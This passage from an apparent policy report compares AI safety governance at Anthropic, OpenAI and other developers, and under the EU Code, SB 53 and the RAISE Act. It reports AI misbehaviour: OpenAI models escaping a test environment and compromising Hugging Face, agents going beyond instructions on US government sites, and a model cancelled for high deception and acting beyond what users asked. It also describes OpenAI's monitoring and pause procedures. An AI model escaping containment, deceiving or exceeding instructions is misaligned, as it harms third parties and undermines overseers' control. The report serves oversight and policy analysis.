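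So the burden of proof was on showing safety, as a safety engineer would want. The public record doesn't show how much of this was the RSO's doing, and the chief executive may have wanted the same thing.

But Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before that release. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell whether a company changed such a standard because the standard was wrong or because the company was about to miss it.

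### How the promise to pause changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

The new version splits the old promise into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to promote the recommendations but "cannot commit to following" them alone. The recommendations now include the strong standard, that a developer should be able to make a convincing argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on the safety goals in it, but it describes these as public goals rather than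 hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also thought that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions.

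In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety policy advocate, listed the change among his complaints about Anthropic because the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and filtering biology questions aggressively.

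Amodei's examples are relevant to whether Anthropic's leaders care about safety. They do not quite answer Calvin, who argues that a promise binds a company even when its leaders would prefer not to keep it. The best reply to Calvin is probably that the old promise would not have bound Anthropic's leaders either, because the company could rewrite it with its own board's approval and has done so.

Anthropic must still delay in two cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must also hold back if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker. Neither duty applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor.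 Both depend on knowing a lot about other companies' secret work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

Under the old policy, the RSO could justify a refusal by pointing to a threshold and a missing safeguard, and the chief executive would have had to dispute one or the other. Now the RSO has to judge whether an assessment is adequate and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In principle, this lets the RSO object to a danger that no list anticipated. But it also makes a refusal much easier to dispute, because an officer who relies on judgment is in a weaker position against a determined superior than one who can cite a rule.

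### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the documents Anthropic produced in 2026. Its reviews are the best public evidence on the quality of what the RSO approves.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would help in some places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher about that part of the February Risk Report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research as very low. The rating could still be correct, but METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The chief executive and the RSO are supposed to catch inadequately supported claims before they approve a report.

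Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment from very low to low. It also worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its screening software. This lapse is more serious than those of 2024 because the screening was a central part of the protections activated in May 2025, and the February rating had relied on it. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap earlier, so the RSO could not have considered it.

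The LTBT had not used its new power to demand an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic arranged reviews anyway, on terms that varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But because Anthropic could have suppressed the review, the reviewers had less independence than they would have in a compulsory review under the RSP's terms.

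METR got much more access for its next review, including private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

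Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to reveal that the redactions existed, so the public at least knows what kind of evidence is missing. The review was also poorly timed, appearing almost four months after the date the report covered and four days before Anthropic released a new model.

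### The threshold in November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

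Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other factors slow it down. The revisions did not keep the threshold permanently out of reach.

The policy lets the RSO decide how to interpret the outside review requirement after the announcement. Compulsory review depends on a *model* crossing the threshold, but Anthropic has declared that the *company* has met it while its newest model has not. On a strict reading, no review is compulsory yet, though a more cautious reading is that a company expecting such models soon should act as if it already had one.

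On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a general halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable but that developers must slow down, and he presents Anthropic's own steps as voluntary. The RSP has explicitly allowed voluntary pauses since April.

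Anthropic has paused releases nine months after giving up its promise to do so, which is some evidence for Amodei's view that the company will act without being bound. But a pause on general release does not stop Anthropic from training models or using them internally, and automated research happens through internal use. A voluntary pause can also end whenever the people who chose it change their minds. The next release would then need the RSO's approval, and the RSO could not cite a rule to justify refusing.

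## What can OpenAI's preparedness head and safety committees decide?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can release a model without any safety official's approval. The preparedness staff test models for dangerous capabilities, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior employees, recommends what to do about the results. The chief executive or a chosen delegate then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. On paper, the head of preparedness therefore has less power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval Anthropic's chief executive needs.

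OpenAI has still delayed or stopped work on its own models several times since July 2026. It has explained why at some length but said very little about who decided.

### Testing, advice, decision and oversight

The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a public policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and requiring safeguards. OpenAI tracks whether models can help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. The policy covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

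Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, since it could do harm before any customer uses it.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also gets a Safeguards Report, which describes how harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk remains.

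| Body | What it does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness staff | Test models and report the results | SAG, which decides what the results mean |
| SAG | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards | Chief executive or designate |
| Chief executive or designate | Accepts the remaining risk and decides whether to release | Board |
| SSC | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Board |

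The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can do more than advise. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, and it can ask for slower and more thorough tests. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model.

But the chief executive or designate appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The chair is expected to rotate, so a troublesome chair could be replaced within a year without being dismissed. OpenAI also tells the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

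OpenAI also explicitly denies the SAG a veto. The company's leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This is sensible in an emergency, when a committee that could block action by failing to meet would be a danger, but the rule is not limited to emergencies.

### A release that the advisers want to delay

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model next week. The automated tests put it just below the High threshold for biological weapons, but one tester notices that the model did much better when she gave it more time. She includes this in the Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds the result worrying and asks for a study with outside biologists, which would take six weeks.

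The chief executive can wait for the study, or can decide that the automated tests are good enough and release the model on time, even if nobody on the SAG has changed their mind. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but it does not require the chief executive to respond in writing. For a major release, OpenAI also publishes its reasons for going ahead, but it doesn't have to mention that the SAG disagreed.

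The tester, like any employee, can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. She can also report concerns about how the company is carrying out the framework. This channel is broader than Anthropic's, which is for reporting breaches. However, releasing a model against the SAG's advice breaks no rule, so an investigator might find nothing to correct.

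The board could reverse the decision if it learned of it in time. Even a late reversal would help somewhat, because OpenAI runs its main models on its own computers and can withdraw one quickly. It would help much less if somebody had already used the model to design a weapon.

### What the board no longer receives automatically

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework that December. The board's power to reverse a decision and the ban on filibusters are worded almost identically in both versions. The versions differ more in how the board would learn of a decision it might want to reverse.

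Under the 2023 rules, the preparedness team wrote a monthly report that went to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. When the SAG chair sent a case to the leadership, the board got it too. Directors were to receive documents without having to ask for them, and the leadership was to consult the directors on SAG appointments.

None of these duties is in the 2025 version. The SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions or demand reports. OpenAI may still send its directors a lot of information, but they can no longer cite a rule that entitles them to it automatically. A director who has to ask for a report must first suspect that something is worth asking about, and filtered safety information tends to prevent that suspicion.

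The 2025 version no longer mentions the preparedness team. In 2023 the team's duties included forecasting risks, looking for dangers that nobody had listed, and asking the SAG for an urgent decision when a risk developed quickly. The 2025 version keeps the urgent procedure, but the request now comes from "we", and neither the team nor its head has a defined part in it.

OpenAI also changed the test that models must pass. In 2023 it could release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower. It measured this by retesting the model with its safeguards on, an approach it later called flawed. That criticism seems fair, because a model that refuses to answer will look harmless until someone finds a way past the refusal. Under the newer standard, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This allows a better analysis of each safeguard but gives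 the decision-maker more room for judgement.

Some outside checks also became weaker. The 2023 version promised audits by qualified third parties, while the 2025 version provides for outside testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and it is available. OpenAI also gave lower priority to its safety drills, which the SAG was supposed to call at least once a year, partly to show how the organisation would react to an emergency under commercial pressure. OpenAI preferred to spend the effort on continuously trying to defeat its own safeguards.

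The 2025 version added a way to relax the requirements. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own, provided that:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- it announces the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

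At Anthropic, a case that relies heavily on this kind of argument needs the consent of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive can accept such a case, though the public announcement would make it hard to do so quietly. The chief executive also decides on changes to the framework after hearing the SAG's recommendation, and the board can reverse those decisions.

### Can the Safety and Security Committee stop a release?

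OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can probably stop a model release, although the Preparedness Framework gives the power to reverse decisions to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, originally sat on the SSC, but he had left by September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee. That month, the news report *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* compared it with Meta's Oversight Board, none of whose members are directors of Meta. The SSC's members are OpenAI directors, so the committee is independent of the company's managers but not of its board.

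When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. This appears to give the committee a real veto over management, which presumably only the full board could overrule. The veto's value depends on what the committee is told, and the framework written six months earlier had reduced what the company must send it.

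OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It assigns responsibility to companies rather than to a named official. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. For decisions about releases, the framework refers back to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides.

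The head of preparedness may propose changes to the new document, as may the head of safety systems, the SAG, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and senior executives. The legal department runs the process, and important changes go to the SSC and the Irish directors "for oversight". Proposing changes is the only power that OpenAI gives the head of preparedness by title in this document or either version of the Preparedness Framework.

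The new framework requires OpenAI to document why it accepts a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is useful because a later reviewer can check whether those conditions have arisen. But the documentation mainly covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases.

### The head of preparedness and the disputed team

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, was OpenAI's first head of preparedness. The company moved him to other research in July 2024. The post later became vacant, and Altman advertised it publicly in December 2025. Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic, took the job in early 2026.

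The SAG and the chief executive could keep working during the vacancy, and releases could continue, because no rule required a head of preparedness to sign anything. If a technical authority at NASA left without a successor, the vacancy would be harder to ignore, since projects would still need somebody to rule on their waivers.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research staff under one vice president. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team that month. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which was updated on 18 August to include the company's response.

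Nobody disputes that a reorganisation took place, but the two accounts disagree about whether a distinct team survived it. They could be closer than they sound. If a company moves most of a team's members into research groups and keeps a few people under the old name, a departing employee might say that it had disbanded the team and a spokesperson might say that it had not. It is unclear whether this happened at OpenAI.

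The safety work continued in some form. On 1 September OpenAI described a "preparedness evaluation" of its newest model, and later that month Saachi Jain was still speaking publicly as head of safety systems. The independence of the results depends less on the team's name than on who sets its members' pay and priorities. Under the merger, the vice president responsible for safety is also responsible for research, so a tester may end up reporting bad news to someone whose project it would delay. But testers who sit with researchers should hear about problems sooner.

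### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the danger fully, and nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

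One team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, and an alert followed on 27 June. The leaders who handled an incident on 5 July apparently did not know the full history. OpenAI's public statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the earlier signs.

If the signs stayed with the people who first saw them, this is closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy than to a cover-up. A leader who hears about one odd event can reasonably treat it as a fault to repair, but might stop the tests on learning that it was the third in six weeks.

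OpenAI's rules did not make clear who should receive such signs. The SAG mainly reviews models before release, and an internal test is not a release. The framework does cover important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it requires protection against misbehaviour when models with High cyber capability are used internally at large scale. A test of a few models could easily fall outside both provisions. NASA's technical authorities have a similar difficulty when a project's managers see no reason to request a waiver.

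The monthly report that OpenAI dropped in 2025 might have helped. A report at the end of June could have presented the May signs and the June alert together to the SAG, the leadership and the board at the same time, but only if the preparedness team had heard about both.

OpenAI's automated monitoring also did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had concentrated on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It later concluded from further testing that the safeguards already used in its products would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to its own tests.

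Reducing safeguards to measure a dangerous ability is legitimate, much as engineers test a part until it breaks. But it makes an exception to the normal protections, so someone has to decide whether the remaining ones are good enough. OpenAI's framework does not clearly give that decision to anyone who isn't involved in the research.

On 24 July, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and under the SSC's oversight, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The day before, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. Overseeing an investigation is useful, but it comes too late for a committee to prevent the harm.

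### Thirty minutes to explain an alarm

One OpenAI reform lets staff well below the chief executive stop work. A new monitoring system examines what models do during training and testing, and passes suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

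This reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced. The people who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong, and they must stop if there is doubt. All three teams also get the warning at once, so fewer managers could soften it.

The arrangement has weaknesses. The research team shares the decision, even though a pause would stop its own work. OpenAI has not explained who can restart a paused run or what happens if the three teams disagree. The alarm also responds only to behaviour that the monitors recognise, so the company still needs people to report things that merely seem strange.

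The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI requires it for tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.) A project manager under pressure would have a reason to ask for less monitoring, so it matters who can grant an exception, which is also unclear.

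### Holding back Astra

The next decision concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The test results were only a few days old. A model with Critical capability can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

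News of a danger had therefore passed quickly from the testers to the people who could act on it, and then to the public. OpenAI also acted without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

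On 18 August OpenAI described wider pauses. The table includes these and two further decisions in September.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | A significant part was still paused on 18 August |
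| By 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Restarted on 28 August |
| Late September | Training of its latest models | OpenAI said it would resume once it had more safeguards |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

The pauses were narrower than some headlines suggested. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that other research and product work continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Still, the pauses were more than symbolic, since OpenAI reported "great cost" and delays to its research.

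OpenAI used "we" throughout its three statements about Astra in August and on 1 September, without naming the person or body that decided. Under the framework, the SAG was supposed to judge whether Astra had reached the threshold, and Altman or someone he had chosen was supposed to decide what to do about it. That is probably what happened, but outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG asked for the pauses, whether Altman went further than it wanted, or whether the SSC had a say.

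If the safety staff secured the pauses despite resistance, OpenAI's advisers have more influence than their formal powers suggest. If Altman wanted the pauses anyway, they show little about what would happen when he and the advisers disagree.

### How Astra became safe enough to release

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first model to do so, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, 27 days after the first warning about the model's capabilities.

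OpenAI gave evidence for this judgement. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as software that screens conversations, would have had to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, at first to a small group of testers.

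These are large improvements, and the second result addresses the failure that had just happened. But the company designed the tests, ran them and decided that the results were good enough, while competing to release better models. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

The framework's rule for Critical models may have been stricter than the pauses. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The 2025 document specifies safeguards and controls only for High models. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not publish an update first. Some work on Astra continued in August under tighter security, and the large training run for future versions restarted four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

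OpenAI can reasonably argue that it did specify a standard. In early August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and by the time it was sure, it had described and put in place much stronger protections. However, it wrote that standard while a finished model was waiting for release, which invites the same suspicion as Anthropic's last-minute change to its security rules. The people who wrote the new requirements may have chosen the right ones, but they knew which ones Astra could meet.

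### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the incidents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

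The condition is sensible but doesn't specify whether the SAG, the research vice president or Altman must be confident. The delay between the incidents in the summer and the pause in late September also raises a question about filtering. The decision-makers may have learned of the incidents late, or they may have known earlier and not thought a pause necessary until the public was about to find out. It may also have taken weeks to work out what the agents had done.

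Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. The launch had been planned for October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain explained that the model had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

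This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product for safety. Astra had been released less than four weeks earlier as the company's best-behaved model so far, and the next version behaved worse. OpenAI could have missed this if it had relied on the earlier results or assumed that each version would improve on the last. Evidently its testers found the problem and someone with enough authority listened to them.

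Jain publicly explained the decision, but that does not show that she made it. She described it as a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) places the cancellation amid a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Lawmakers were also putting pressure on the company, so its leaders had reasons to be cautious that had little to do with the advice they received.

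It is also unclear which rule GPT-6.1 failed. Deception is not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI formally tracks, although the framework requires safeguards for highly capable models to withstand it. The SAG may have found that the safeguards did not, or the leadership may have decided that customers would not want an agent that misreported its work. Both are good reasons to hold a model back, but the second leaves the next chief executive free to apply a lower standard.

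### The revision that OpenAI promised

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would develop the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing document. Constantin (2026) reported the plan the same day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them against misuse after release. This covers much of what the revision was meant to cover, but the April 2025 document still seems to determine who decides, including for Critical models, which OpenAI did not have when it wrote the rules.

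## What do other AI developers and the law require?

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each promise to release a model only if its remaining risk is acceptable, but none of them publicly gives an independent safety officer the power to block a release. The law does not require this either. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for a senior risk officer who does not also run research, but gives that officer no veto. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own arrangements and follow them, and New York's RAISE Act will soon require much the same.

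### Who approves a risky model

The four companies' current rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and a framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The companies may have more detailed internal rules.

| Company | Who approves a risky model | Can a named person or committee refuse? | Whom they report to | Is the board told? |
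|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | That function can, but Google does not identify it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer can | Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, whose own superior is not stated | Board oversees compliance, with no stated duty to tell it of each decision |
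| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Those officers can, but Microsoft does not give their titles | Not stated | Board oversees the framework, with no stated duty to tell it of each decision |
| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named | Not stated | Not stated |

Meta is the only one of the four companies where an outsider can identify who decides, and the safety specialist there works for that person. None of the four promises to send the board a risk assessment, or the objections to it, before or after a release. A director at any of them may therefore have to ask for this information, as a director at OpenAI now does.

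Meta's two passages on approval do not quite agree. One lets the Chief AI Officer *or* the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The other makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the Director wanted another month of testing and the Chief AI Officer wanted to launch, the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director, would presumably prevail. Meta recruited its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, while rebuilding its AI organisation after a disastrous model release, according to Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026). He therefore has a strong interest in the success of the models he is supposed to judge. He must also ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power, so the Director depends on him for resources.

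Google DeepMind has a real checkpoint, since a "governance function" has to accept the remaining risk before a release. The same rule covers risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant threshold. But readers cannot tell whether this function is a committee of safety experts or a group of product managers. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section "thin". The section is one paragraph long, and its main claim, that the company has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", closely follows the wording of the EU Code. Google can also treat weak safeguards on other companies' models as a reason to consider its own release less risky. Anthropic needs its board's consent to rely heavily on that argument, but Google's framework has no similar step.

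At Microsoft, staff send the executive officers the test results from before and after they add safeguards, along with a recommendation. The officers must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model can do. Microsoft's framework doesn't limit who can act as an officer's delegate, so in principle the delegate could be someone responsible for meeting a launch date. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. It published this version of the framework in February 2026, the same month Anthropic gave up a similar promise.

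xAI's rules have become vaguer. The company will proceed only if risks "are determined to be acceptable", but it does not specify who determines this. The previous version, which xAI (2025) last updated in December, had "risk owners" who carried out periodic audits. It let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It also set two numerical limits for release:

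- the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry
- it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

The second limit was generous, but an employee could at least cite it. The June version keeps the risk owners but omits their audits, the promise about anonymous reports and both limits. xAI may still do some of these things without publishing them.

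The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth, with a failing grade. The index covers much more than who approves a model, so it only loosely supports the comparison here.

### The four responsibilities in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can comply by following the Code or by other methods. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

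In that chapter, the European Commission divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, and to the managers under them.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes carrying out risk assessments, belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
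- **Assurance** belongs to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the whole process is adequate.

The third role is the closest to an independent safety officer. Its holder "must not also be responsible" for core business that may create the risk, such as research and product development. Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under this scheme, a chief science officer could own the risk but could not be the executive who monitors it.

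The monitoring executive is separate from research but not from the chief executive, and has no stated power to refuse a release, no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The head of research still manages the risk, much as a project manager at NASA remains responsible for safety. A monitor who finds a problem can only persuade the head of research to act or alert more senior people.

Even the separation is not strictly compulsory. Companies that follow the pattern, as appropriate for their risks, are presumed to have met the requirement, but a company could allocate the work differently and argue that its arrangement was suitable. Smaller companies can also use a simpler version, with one board member responsible for oversight.

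The Code does better on resources. A signatory's leadership must oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get appropriate staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". That access guards against structural secrecy.

Signatories must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it in the EU, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 working days late if it has an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office therefore gets a much fuller account than the public does, but the company does not need its permission to release the model.

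### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" developers, which train the largest models, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework, defined in CounselStack's copy of the law as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" and how it reviews tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model.

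SB 53 does not require an independent officer or a veto. A company could apparently comply by writing that its chief executive makes every decision alone, if that were true and the framework covered everything else on the list. xAI's governance section is two sentences long, and it is unclear whether California would consider that sufficient. The law also creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

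California's frontier AI law gives the state some information that managers might prefer to withhold. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists this among the law's six main obligations. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that covered only released models would have missed that kind of danger.

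New York's legislature passed a stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required developers to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance. The senior person did not have to be independent and could have been the head of research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats both laws as part of an emerging consensus on "implementing and publishing safety frameworks". Like SB 53, the amended RAISE Act lets the developer choose who can refuse a release.

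These laws have still changed what companies publish. In its change log, Microsoft attributes its February 2026 revision to the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Google added its governance section two months later.

### What protects staff who report a danger

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report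 with an officer or director accused in it.

Meta is developing a channel of this kind, but plans to send every report to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This may discourage employees from complaining about the Chief AI Officer, even if they are promised anonymity. Anthropic lets employees report to someone who does not work under its Responsible Scaling Officer.

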